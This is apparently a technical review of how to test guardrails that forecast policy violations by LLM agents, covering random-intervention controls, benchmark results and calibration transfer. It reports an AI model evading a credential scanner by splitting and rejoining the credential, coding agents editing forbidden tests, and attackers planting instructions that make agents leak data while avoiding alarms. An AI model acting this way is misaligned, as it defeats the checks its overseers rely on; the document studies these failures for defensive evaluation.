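An agent that takes fewer actions breaks fewer rules, so a guardrail can reduce violations without forecasting anything. Suppose a guardrail has a 20% chance of ending the run before each action, at random. A violation that would have occurred on the eighth action then happens 0.8⁸ = 17% as often. The guardrail prevents 83% of such violations, but it also stops 83% of eight-step tasks from finishing.

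Real agents show the same link between activity and violations. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) found that violations accumulate as runs get longer. Forecasting may also help just by making the agent think about safety, regardless of the predicted probability. In the household benchmark *IS-Bench* (2025), reasoning about safety made agents safer but lowered their task success.

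In ProbGuard's household test, halting at the strictest threshold reduced unsafe runs by 38 percentage points, to 2.60%. A guardrail that refused 82% of tasks at random would complete just as many tasks and leave about 7.1% of runs unsafe, a reduction of 33.5 points. ProbGuard's warnings did much better against random refusal, leaving 14.07% of runs unsafe compared with 32.7% at the same completion rate. Only a test with random warnings could show how much of that gain came from the forecasts.

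Some published scores do not measure the effect on the agent. The "safety rate" in *DreamGuard*, for example, is the share of unsafe runs that the guardrail flags, not the share of violations that it prevents.

### The comparisons a fair test needs

A fair test runs the same agent on the same tasks under several conditions.

| Condition | Information for the agent | Power to block actions |
|---|---|---|
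| No forecast | None | None |
| Advice | The real forecast | None |
| Gate | The real forecast | Blocks actions with a high forecast risk |
| Corrupted forecast | False or meaningless text | As for the gate, or reversed |
| Random gate | None | Blocks as often as the real gate, but at random |

Comparing an agent that receives the forecast as advice with one that receives no forecast shows whether the information helps. Comparing a gate that blocks actions based on the forecast with one that blocks at random shows whether the forecaster picks the right actions to block. If meaningless text works as well as the real explanation, the explanation's content doesn't help. Every comparison also has to count completed tasks, because a fall in both violations and completions may only mean that the agent is doing less.

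The same design would work for a Markov chain. A tester could shuffle the stored probabilities among the states, adjust the threshold to keep the number of alarms the same, and see whether violations increase.

Vasudev and colleagues included random interventions in their study of task failures. Their failure predictor scored an example from a failed run higher than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. The table shows how often Qwen-3-8B answered HotPotQA questions correctly when different rules triggered a rollback.

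| Rule for intervening | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the predictor | 49.0% |
| Only after step five | 53.0% |
| Predictor, threshold 0.6 | 51.0% |
| Predictor, threshold 0.7 | 54.0% |

At a threshold of 0.6, the predictor beat random interventions by two points, well within the sampling error for 100 questions. Avoiding early interventions worked about as well as the predictor's best setting. Vasudev and colleagues counted only the interventions in runs that would otherwise have failed, and estimated that perfect prediction would raise success by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent's model. Most of the harm therefore came from how the agents reacted to being interrupted.

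Another useful control gives the agent the verdict without the explanation. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an outside checker accepts or rejects an agent's successive attempts at a task. The share of wasted attempts was similar whether the agent received the measured results (0.50) or only the verdict (0.56). With three runs of each version, the test could have detected only a large difference.

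Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise each decision within a run. In their test with a customer-service agent, a coin flip decides whether a proposed tool call goes to a reviewer or straight to execution. The run then continues, with a new coin flip at the next eligible call. The effect of intervening after a history h is

b(h) = E[Y | h, intervene now] − E[Y | h, do not intervene now]

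where Y is the outcome at the end of the run and later interventions stay random in both cases. Since only chance separates the two groups of calls, a difference in outcomes shows the effect of the intervention.

This design could test a violation forecaster directly if the testers recorded the forecast before each coin flip. An invented example:

| Forecast | Violations with an intervention | Violations without | Effect |
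|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | 20 of 200 | 60 of 200 | −20 points |
| Below 30% | 40 of 2,000 | 60 of 2,000 | −1 point |

The forecaster is useful here because it identifies the moments when an intervention prevents the most violations. If interventions had the same effect in both rows, intervening at random would work equally well.

Sawarni and colleagues tested reviews and hostile messages, not forecasts. Reviews improved task success for several kinds of order handling, but in a second benchmark their effect varied between agents and skills. In a third benchmark, hostile feedback made coding agents more likely to edit tests they were forbidden to touch, particularly in situations such as when the work was nearly finished and the tests contradicted each other. Testers cannot add up the effects of single interventions to get the effect of a whole guardrail, because each intervention changes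 what the agent does next.

### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, by Zhao and colleagues, reports most of these comparisons, with four language models as agents. In the main tests, each model also served as its own forecaster, prompted to predict the consequences of a proposed action in the style of SafePred, the guardrail by Chen and colleagues. With advice, the agent could consult the forecaster and ignore its answer. With the gate, the forecaster checked every eligible action. If it blocked one, the agent received an explanation, and the revised action had to pass a new check.

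One of the two test environments was HarnessAudit, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Its 210 tasks are harmless requests in eight areas, including finance and healthcare, and each comes with tools and files that the agent must leave alone. The adherence score falls with every violation, and falls further for severe ones. The completion score gives credit for finished parts of a task. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

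| Agent model | Adherence: no forecast | Advice | Gate | Completion: no forecast | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate raised adherence for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT, and hardly changed for the other two. Liu and colleagues' overall score multiplies adherence by a weighted average that consists mostly of completion, so that an idle agent scores badly. Multiplying the average adherence and completion in the table approximates this score. The gate raised this product for every model, by 1.5 to 5.9 points, so inactivity alone doesn't explain the gains on HarnessAudit.

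Advice was less reliable, lowering adherence by 3.4 points for Qwen and 1.9 for GLM. Qwen's adherence also fell by 5.9 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash supplied the forecasts and by 4.8 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Qwen's three published scores without forecasts range from 76.8 to 78.8, so chance is unlikely to explain all three drops. GLM's smaller drop could easily be noise.

The agents consulted the forecaster in 25% to 47% of HarnessAudit runs. They changed the proposed action after about nine in ten consultations. Most of these changes did not make an unsafe action safe, since the recorded rate of unsafe-to-safe corrections was between 0% and 20%.

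The other environment was IS-Bench. The table shows the share of scored runs in which the agent completed the household task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent model | No forecast | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Only Gemini did better with the gate. GPT never consulted the forecaster in this environment, but its result was 5.5 points lower when advice was available than when it wasn't. That difference must come from chance or from the instructions about the optional forecaster, so other differences of this size are hard to interpret.

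Even Gemini's gain is doubtful. The percentages match 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without forecasts and 31 in 94 with the gate. If those counts are right, the number of safe successes hardly changed, and the gain could come from excluding runs without a score. Comparing only tasks scored in both conditions would show whether the gain is real.

The gate also greatly increased token use. On HarnessAudit, the average task used about 135,000 tokens without forecasts, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate (6.3 times the original amount). On IS-Bench, the gate raised the average from 45,000 to 141,000 (3.2 times the original amount). Each check sends the rules and the history to the forecaster again, and each blocked action requires a revision and another check.

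### Predictions at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs. Each model predicted whether a particular action would be risky and which rules it would break. The first horizon was the proposed action itself, and the longest was the sixth action on HarnessAudit and the third on IS-Bench. The models either judged the later action directly or first predicted the steps leading up to it. Some received the full rules for the task, while others received rules extracted from other runs or, on IS-Bench, only general safety guidance.

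In Zhao and colleagues' results, recall, the share of risky actions the forecaster catches, often fell after the first horizon while accuracy stayed fairly stable. They published these results as curves without exact values. An invented example with 1,000 actions, 50 of them risky, shows how recall can fall while accuracy stays fairly stable.

| Horizon | Risky actions caught | Safe actions flagged | Recall | Accuracy |
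|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 of 50 | 30 of 950 | 80% | 96% |
| 6 | 10 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 20% | 95% |

For Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, recall was lower at every later horizon than at the first, whichever rules and method it used, but it did not fall steadily. At the sixth action, predicting the intermediate steps gave higher accuracy than direct judgement but caught fewer risky actions. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had steadier recall when it judged later actions directly. On IS-Bench, some curves recovered at the later horizons.

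These tests score yes-or-no answers against the one continuation that the agent happened to take. Suppose 100 prefixes each have a 30% chance of a violation at the fourth action. A forecaster that had these exact probabilities would get the highest accuracy by always answering "no", which would be right in about 70 cases but give a recall of zero. The problem is smaller at the first horizon, because the forecaster can see the proposed action. Some of the fall in recall may therefore come from variation in what the agent does next rather than from poor forecasting. To separate the two, a tester would have to collect probabilities and check them against many continuations of each prefix.

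Another difficulty is that scoring each action separately can understate how useful a forecast is. If a model predicts a leak at the third action and the agent leaks data at the fourth, the forecast counts as one false alarm and one miss. Yet a guardrail that intervenes when a leak is predicted anywhere in the next four actions would have been right to do so. Zhao and colleagues also leave out horizons that extend past the end of a run, so the scores for later actions come disproportionately from long runs.

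All seven forecasters are prompted language models, so the results provide little evidence about how a Markov chain or a network fitted to an agent's own runs would perform. Those runs could provide better information about what the agent tends to do.

### Corrupted and verified forecasts

To find out whether the content of the forecasts matters, Zhao and colleagues altered what the gate told the agent. The results for Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit were:

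| Feedback | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Real forecast | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| Check in a sandbox | 84.71 | 78.30 |

The irrelevant version replaced the explanation with a harmless remark, such as one about the folders in the workspace. Compared with real forecasts, adherence rose by 3.46 points and completion fell by 10.49. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent can become safer without using the content of the prediction.

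However, the irrelevant text replaced only the explanation, the numerical score and the advice. The gate could still use the forecaster's real verdict on whether the action was risky. The result therefore shows that the gate can improve adherence without a useful explanation, but not that it can do so without a useful forecast.

The real explanations mainly helped the agent finish its work. Adherence multiplied by completion was 70.1 with real forecasts, 63.7 with irrelevant text and 64.2 with no gate. Removing, replacing or garbling the explanation also lowered completion for GLM and Gemini. These changes raised adherence for GLM but lowered it for Gemini, so the explanation's effect on safety depends on the model.

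*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a similar benefit in a monitor that blocks tool calls containing made-up details. Replacing a generic warning with specific feedback on the error reduced false blocks from 9.4% to 2.9%. But in four comparisons by Vasudev and colleagues, removing the text while keeping the intervention changed success by at most 2.3 points, and in one the agent did better without the text.

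The inverted version reversed the verdict too, so the gate blocked actions with a low forecast risk and let risky ones through. Adherence was still higher than with real forecasts because the agent finished very little; Gemini reached a perfect adherence score of 100 with a completion score of 4.7. This gate probably blocks far more often than the real one, because most actions are low-risk, so it cannot replace a control gate that blocks at random and equally often. Without that control, it is unclear how much of Qwen's 8.3-point gain from the real gate came from choosing the right actions to block.

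The sandbox version replaced the forecast with the actual result of running the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Adherence stayed about the same as with forecasts for Qwen and GLM, but rose from 72.2 to 82.4 for Gemini, with slightly higher completion. Gemini apparently predicted immediate effects poorly and could benefit from better predictions. For Qwen and GLM, something else must cause most of the remaining violations. One likely cause is that the sandbox tests only the next action, so a harmful sequence can pass if each action looks acceptable by itself.

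Individual runs show other ways a warning can fail. In one IS-Bench task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a power strip. The gate blocked the pour and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow the agent to do so. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster gave a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The gate therefore allowed the pour with the strip still on, and the run failed its safety check.

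In one HarnessAudit run, the forecaster advising an agent detected no risk. The agent then filed a compliance report, and the benchmark recorded an access violation. Agents sometimes acted safely without a forecaster; for example, one switched off an electric fan before cleaning it. Zhao and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common each pattern is.

### Agents with an accurate simulator

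In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) eliminated prediction errors by giving nine models that process text and images an exact copy of the environment. An agent could try an action in the copy before taking it. The tasks were navigation, robot manipulation and two grid puzzles. The study measured task success, not rule violations.

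Access to the simulator lowered average success by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models. One model's average stayed the same, GPT-5-mini's rose by two points and GPT-5's rose by one. GPT-5's success rose more, from 77% to 89%, on a puzzle where the agent must reach a target without falling through ice.

Some models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 tried it at least once in 21% of tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every task and lost eight points. When Qian and colleagues required every model to simulate before acting, the models did worse on average than they did without a simulator.

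Qian and colleagues found that agents often kept replanning, misread the simulated outcome or used it only to confirm their first idea. Runs with more simulations also succeeded less often, possibly because agents simulate more on hard tasks. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should propose several possibilities and compare their simulated outcomes.

The same habit of seeking confirmation appears in the compliance case. It is a problem mainly when forecasts serve as advice, because a gate can block an action even if the agent misunderstands the forecast. The agent then still has to find a safe alternative.

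### Evidence from deployment

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a guardrail that follows whole runs in real use, and an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them again while the program was running, so the scanner never received the whole credential.

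OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the entire run so far for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. As OpenAI describes it, the monitor detects a bypass already under way rather than forecasting one. OpenAI mentions no violation probability, time horizon or threshold.

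OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were of low severity. It gives no counts, detection rate or false alarm rate. The model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, and tasks chosen for past misbehaviour cannot be used to measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

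OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. But it had also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and given users more control, so this record cannot show how much the monitor contributed.

A randomised test in deployment could separate these effects, but it would need many sessions. Suppose a guardrail halves the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. A company would need about 4,700 sessions with the guardrail and 4,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. On a benchmark where the rate falls from 20% to 10%, about 200 runs in each group would be enough. A company could limit the deployment test to violations it can reverse and keep the guardrail active for all others.

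## Checking whether a forecaster transfers to other agents and tasks

A guardrail test covers one agent, one set of tasks and one set of tools, but companies change all three. Transfer is how well a forecaster works on agents, tasks or conditions it was not built on. Transfer depends on what has changed, because each change makes a different part of the forecaster less reliable.

| Change | Part that fails | Example |
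|---|---|---|
| New agent model | Transition rates | The new model removes customers' names before sending a file more often than the old one did |
| New task type | Transition rates, sometimes states | An agent that wrote reports now handles refunds, and no state records a refund |
| New tools | States | A new tool creates public links, but the rules treat it as an ordinary file tool |
| New policy | Labels | The company now forbids sending internal data outside, so some runs with a "safe" label were violations |
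| Hostile input | Transition rates, in a way the attacker chooses | A planted instruction makes the agent leak data from a state that used to be harmless |

The threshold for raising an alarm can fail when the agent or task changes. A threshold based on how bad a missed violation is relative to a false alarm remains right as long as the probabilities are right. A threshold chosen to keep false alarms below 5% in old runs may not keep them below 5% for a new agent, because the new agent's runs may get different scores.

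### Right order, wrong probabilities

After a change, a forecaster may still rank situations correctly while all its probabilities are wrong. Suppose a company replaces its agent's language model with a more careful one, and every true violation rate halves:

| Forecast | Runs with each agent | Violations, old agent | Violations, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 20 |
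| 80% | 100 | 80 | 40 |

The three groups are in the same order as before, but the forecasts are now twice as high as they should be. With a threshold of 50%, the guardrail still catches 62% of violations (40 of 65, compared with 80 of 130 before), so its detection rate does not reveal the problem. Its false alarm rate rises from 12% (20 of 170 safe runs) to 26% (60 of 235). With a threshold of 30%, the guardrail would also interrupt the middle group, whose true risk is now only 20%.

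This failure is easy to repair, because halving every forecast restores calibration. If the 10% group had instead had the highest violation rate with the new agent, the forecaster would need new states or new transition rates.

A calibration failure does not show how much skill a forecaster has kept. When Li tested classifiers on traffic from another data set, every label set missed the true label, but the accuracy of the classifiers' top choices ranged from 0.6% to 78%, so some had kept much of their skill while others had lost nearly all of it.

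### A new agent model

Dhodapkar and Pishori built SafetyDrift's chain from runs of Claude Sonnet. To check whether the pattern was specific to Sonnet, they ran Claude Haiku on 20 of their 40 scenarios and compared the 19 Haiku traces with 182 Sonnet traces from the same scenarios.

| Measure | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 19 | 182 |
| Probability of moving from MILD to VIOLATED | 11.6% | 11.9% |
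| Data-handling runs with a violation | 60% | 60% |
| Communication runs with a violation | 100% | 100% |
| Administration runs with a violation | 0% | 2% |
| Debugging runs with a violation | 0% | 5% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori call this evidence preliminary because 19 traces are too few for statistical significance. The 11.6% rate could come from 5 violations in 43 steps that started in MILD, or from 8 in 69. Either way, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to more than 20% per step. If we count only direct moves from MILD to VIOLATED, the probability of a violation within five steps could be anywhere from 23% to 67%. The two models also come from the same company and used the same tools, so the comparison is weak evidence about models from other developers.

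*HazardAuditor* (2026) describes a model that judges recorded runs of computer-using agents. The model had the best result on every reported measure for four agents with different designs and tools: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. On a separate benchmark with runs from four language models, it needed further calibration for some of them. These tests only covered judgements of recorded behaviour, while a forecaster also has to predict what a new agent will do next.

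### An audit of ten agents

In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) directly measured a predictor's calibration on unfamiliar agents. The predictor forecasts whether an agent will complete its task, not whether it will violate a policy. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced the predictor's design in *EarlyEval* to save money on benchmarks by ending runs once their outcome is clear.

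At each step, the predictor turns the prefix into 435 numbers. Of these, 115 describe the agent's actions and the feedback it received, and 320 summarise the text of the task, the actions and the feedback. Two models, each made of many small decision trees, estimate the probability of success and the probability of failure. Platt scaling then corrects both estimates, using runs of the training agents. The predictor ends the run as soon as either probability reaches 95%.

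Cao used 4,989 traces from ten language models working on the 500 software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. For each model, he trained the predictor on the other nine and applied it unchanged to the one left out. The predictor predicted success in 2,465 runs and was right in 2,333 of them. It predicted failure in 357 and was right in 305. It made no prediction in the remaining 2,167 runs, because neither success nor failure reached a probability of 95%.

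The signed calibration gap is the predictor's average confidence when it stops a run minus the share of those predictions that were correct. A positive gap means overconfidence. The table shows the pooled gaps and every gap of at least ten points based on 20 or more predictions.

| Agent model and prediction | Predictions | Gap | Gap after correction for success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, success | 2,465 | +1.9 points | +1.7 points |
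| All models, failure | 357 | +10.6 points | +4.2 points |
| GPT-5-mini, success | 235 | +18.6 points | +14.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, failure | 61 | +11.5 points | +11.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, failure | 41 | +11.1 points | +10.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, failure | 25 | +95.8 points | Not usable |

When the predictor predicted success for GPT-5-mini, its average confidence was 96.9%, but only 78.3% of those runs succeeded, a gap of about 19 points. Excluding Gemini 3 Pro, the published ranges for this gap are about −3 to +19 points for success predictions and about −4 to +11 points for failure predictions.

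All of Gemini 3 Pro's recorded runs are labeled successes, so every prediction of failure had to be wrong, and Cao left this result out of his conclusions. A perfect record on these problems may mean the labels are faulty. If so, the fault also affected the predictors for the other nine models, because those predictors trained on Gemini 3 Pro's runs.

The last column tests a simple explanation, that the gaps arise because some agents succeed more often than the training agents. Cao multiplied the odds of success by

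(success odds of the new agent) / (success odds of the training agents)

This correction requires the true outcomes of the new agent's runs, so it can help explain errors but cannot prevent them. It removed about a quarter of GPT-5-mini's gap and almost none of the two Claude models' gaps. The pooled failure gap fell to 4.2 points, but leaving out Gemini's 25 predictions has the same effect.

The predictors in this design differ slightly because each was trained on a different set of nine models. Cao therefore also left out two models at a time, trained one predictor on the other eight and applied it to the two left out. He did this for all 45 pairs and compared the two corrected gaps within each pair. The median difference was 1.8 points for success predictions (45 usable pairs) and 3.9 points for failure predictions (35 usable pairs). Both are below the five-point minimum he had set in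 advance for broad differences between agents.

Two errors persisted whichever model Cao paired with the target:

| | GPT-5-mini, success | Claude Opus 4.6, failure |
|---|---|---|
| Usable pairs | 9 | 8 |
| Pairs with a positive gap | 9 | 8 |
| Median corrected gap | 13.8 points | 11.1 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 11.7 to 15.9 | 5.1 to 14.9 |
| Median in each half of the tasks | 11.8 and 14.9 | 8.7 and 11.4 |

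One of GPT-5-mini's nine pairs excluded Gemini 3 Pro from training, so Gemini's labels cannot fully explain that error. Tightening the threshold from 90% to 97.5% widened GPT-5-mini's gap from 11.3 to 17.0 points.

Cao concludes that the errors were concentrated in particular targets. The median difference suits this conclusion because one unusual model among ten appears in only 9 of the 45 pairs and barely changes the median. However, the threshold only narrowly separates persistent errors from ordinary ones. A third candidate, failure predictions for a MiniMax model, had a median gap of 7.85 points, just under the threshold of eight. The audit also doesn't include agents from the training data for comparison, so some of the overconfidence may be unrelated to transfer.

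The positive findings come from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Cao repeated the test on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with 29 models and 15,889 traces. The predictor never reached 95% confidence in success for GPT-5-mini, so Cao could not measure that model's failure gap. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 6.2 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 25.6. These results neither confirm nor rule out the error found on SWE-bench Verified.

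The audit suggests that developers of violation forecasters should not rely on an average. A developer who saw only the pooled success gap of 1.9 points would have no reason to suspect that the gap for one model was 18.6 points. Cao recommends checking a predictor's decisions on each new agent before relying on them, but did not test any way to correct the errors. The audit also examined only predictions made with at least 90% confidence, whereas a guardrail against serious violations may need accurate forecasts of probabilities near 3%.

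### A new task type

SafetyDrift's monitor uses a separate matrix for each task type, so it needs the correct task type for each run. If it applies the administration matrix to a communication task, its forecasts will stay below 5% and never reach a threshold of 40%, whatever the agent does. If it applies the communication matrix to an administration task, it will raise an alarm as soon as the task reaches MILD, although only 4% of those runs contained a violation.

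Suppose one in ten communication runs in the test set were mislabeled "administration", and one in ten administration and debugging runs were mislabeled "communication". The monitor would probably detect 34 of the 38 violations instead of 36, and its false alarms could rise from 4 to as many as 7 in 34 safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe both mistakes but did not measure their effect. They write that the pooled model still provides a baseline when the label is wrong, but their monitor uses only the matrix for the assumed type.

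A safer design would weight the forecasts by the probability of each type. From MILD, the five-step forecast is 85.1% for communication and below 5% for administration. If a classifier gives a task a 10% chance of being communication and a 90% chance of being administration, the combined forecast is at most

0.10 × 85.1% + 0.90 × 5% = 13%

This would still trigger an alarm at a threshold of 3%.

Even a correct label may be too coarse, because a new task's risk could be very different from the average for its type. Sonnet violated the policy in 80% of data-handling runs overall, but in 60% of those on the half of the scenarios used in the cross-model check. If both halves have about the same number of runs, the rate in the other half must be close to 100%.

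ProbGuard avoids mixing tasks by learning a separate Markov chain for each driving scenario or household task. Wang and colleagues do not update these chains once the agent is in use, and they leave such updates to future work. A new household task therefore has no chain until someone has recorded runs of it, and a changed agent keeps its old chain until someone replaces it. Moving ProbGuard to a new field also requires a new safety rule, new predicates and a new list of valid transitions. The code for the state descriptions took about 200 lines for the household agent and 250 for the car.

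PrefixGuard learned from a much wider range of runs, covering 17 agent programs and 39 language models across four benchmarks. But Huang and colleagues split the data by run, so every task in the test set also occurs in training. They state that performance on unseen tasks and agents "remains unmeasured". The same data could be used to test the forecaster on one left-out agent at a time, as in Cao's audit.

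Their results do show how much error to expect when nothing has changed. With a target false alarm rate of 10%, the average rate on τ²-Bench was between 10.8% and 13.1%, depending on the horizon, and all 18 trained models exceeded the target. The target holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and all 18 models used the same set. A false alarm rate of 12% on a new agent would therefore be weak evidence of a transfer problem.

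### New tools and new policies

An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, often called a scaffold, which supplies the tools and decides what the model sees at each step. Shi and colleagues tested the two changes separately on TerminalBench. In one test, they removed all runs of the target's language model from the training data, and in the other they removed all runs of its scaffold. With a threshold of 85%, the results were:

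| Missing from the training data | Success predictions that were right | Failure predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| The scaffold | 69.0% | 91.8% |

If the predictor's confidence were accurate, at least 85% of the predictions in every cell would be right. Success predictions fell 16 points short of that with an unfamiliar scaffold, but only three points short with an unfamiliar model. Shi and colleagues say this is because the scaffold controls the order of actions and feedback, which many of the predictor's features describe. Raising the threshold to 95% did not solve the problem. Only 65.6% of success predictions were then right, though these covered just 0.6% of runs. Failure predictions remained reliable, perhaps because repeated errors look much the same in any scaffold.

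A trained judge can fail more completely. *TRACE* (2026) reports tests of judges on recorded runs with different tools and attacks from those in their training data. After ordinary fine-tuning on Pre-Ex-Bench, a judge gave almost the same answer for every run in ASSEBench. A judge trained on ASSEBench did well on R-Judge, but R-Judge contains similar runs and risks to ASSEBench. Success on one new benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a judge will succeed on another, unless the new benchmark really differs from the one used for training.

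Including the tools in the risk score helps when their behaviour changes. Opoku and Banahene summarise several tests in which document retrieval or tool use became less reliable, with a target failure rate of 8% among accepted runs. Rules that scored only the final answer exceeded the target every time, with failure rates between 10.2% and 35.5%. Rules that scored the whole run stayed below it in all but one comparison, even without an adjustment for the change. The exception was the test with a working retrieval program, described earlier.

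Signals from inside the language model have the same weakness. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* warns against treating these signals as direct probabilities of failure, because their meaning depends on the actions available to the agent and the feedback it receives. For example, the same signal could precede a harmless edit in one environment and the deletion of a database in another.

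A new policy changes which runs count as violations, but the old traces may still be useful. Suppose the policy now forbids sending internal data outside the company. SafetyDrift's states record both the level of the data and the use of the network, so a designer can relabel the old runs and refit the chain. If the new policy instead forbids contacting customers at night and the traces contain no times, the designer needs new recordings. In either case, an agent that has read the new policy may behave differently, so the old transition rates are only a starting point.

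### Hostile input

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so they may differ from those in the agent's past runs. Suppose 2% of recorded runs that reached a certain state went on to violate the policy. If an attacker finds a text that makes the agent leak data from that state every time, the true probability in the attacked runs is 100%, but the forecast is still 2%. Even a million more ordinary runs would leave the forecast near 2%, because they would not include the attacker's text.

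Adding known attacks to the training data helps against similar ones. But attackers who can see when the guardrail intervenes can vary their text until an attack succeeds without triggering an alarm. An attack's frequency in past data is a poor predictor of its future frequency, since attackers repeat what works.

The guardrail could miss every attack while keeping its normal false alarm rate. Huang and colleagues' limit on false alarms assumes that future successful runs resemble those in the calibration set, and attacks on other runs don't affect that assumption. For runs that read untrusted text, a low forecast should therefore never override a fixed rule, such as a ban on sending customer records to unknown addresses.

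### After a change of agent

The safest way to start with a changed agent is to run it in an isolated environment on the tasks it will do in practice, while the forecaster records probabilities but does not intervene. The team then compares the forecasts with the outcomes, using one forecast from the same point in each run so that the results are independent.

The number of runs needed depends on how common violations are. The table shows how many runs give an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the true rate is half the forecast.

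| Forecast | True rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | About 40 |
| 20% | 10% | About 110 |
| 2% | 1% | About 1,300 |

The team also has to check that runs with higher forecasts end in violations more often. If 20% of high-forecast runs and 10% of low-forecast runs end in a violation, detecting the difference takes about 200 runs in each group. If the agent does several types of task, the team has to check each type separately, because an average can hide a large error in one of them.

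Suppose the team has 200 runs with a forecast of 10% and 200 with a forecast of 40%. Possible results include:

| Violations in the 10% group | Violations in the 40% group | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | Keep the forecaster |
| 10 | 40 | Recalibrate |
| 30 | 32 | Relearn or withdraw |

Recalibration is enough if the forecaster still ranks runs correctly by risk and its states and labels still fit the new agent or task. Platt scaling has two parameters, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten violations per parameter, or 20 in total. That takes about 200 runs if 10% contain a violation and 2,000 if 1% do. The team can reuse the runs from the comparison for this, but it needs a fresh set of similar size to test the corrected probabilities.

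The designer has to relearn the forecaster if the order has changed or if new tools have made the states misleading. If the states are misleading, the designer has to revise them before collecting data. Dhodapkar and Pishori's estimate of roughly 200 traces is a reasonable minimum for a chain with five risk levels, although rare transitions need more. For ProbGuard, even the weaker of the two sampling guarantees requires at least 185 traces for each chain. The designer then has to test the new forecaster on separate runs.

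Withdrawing the forecaster requires no further runs. It is the right choice if the forecasts no longer separate risky runs from safe ones and relearning would take too many resources, or if violations are so rare that the team cannot collect enough runs to check the probabilities. The guardrail can then continue with reactive checks and human approval for irreversible actions.
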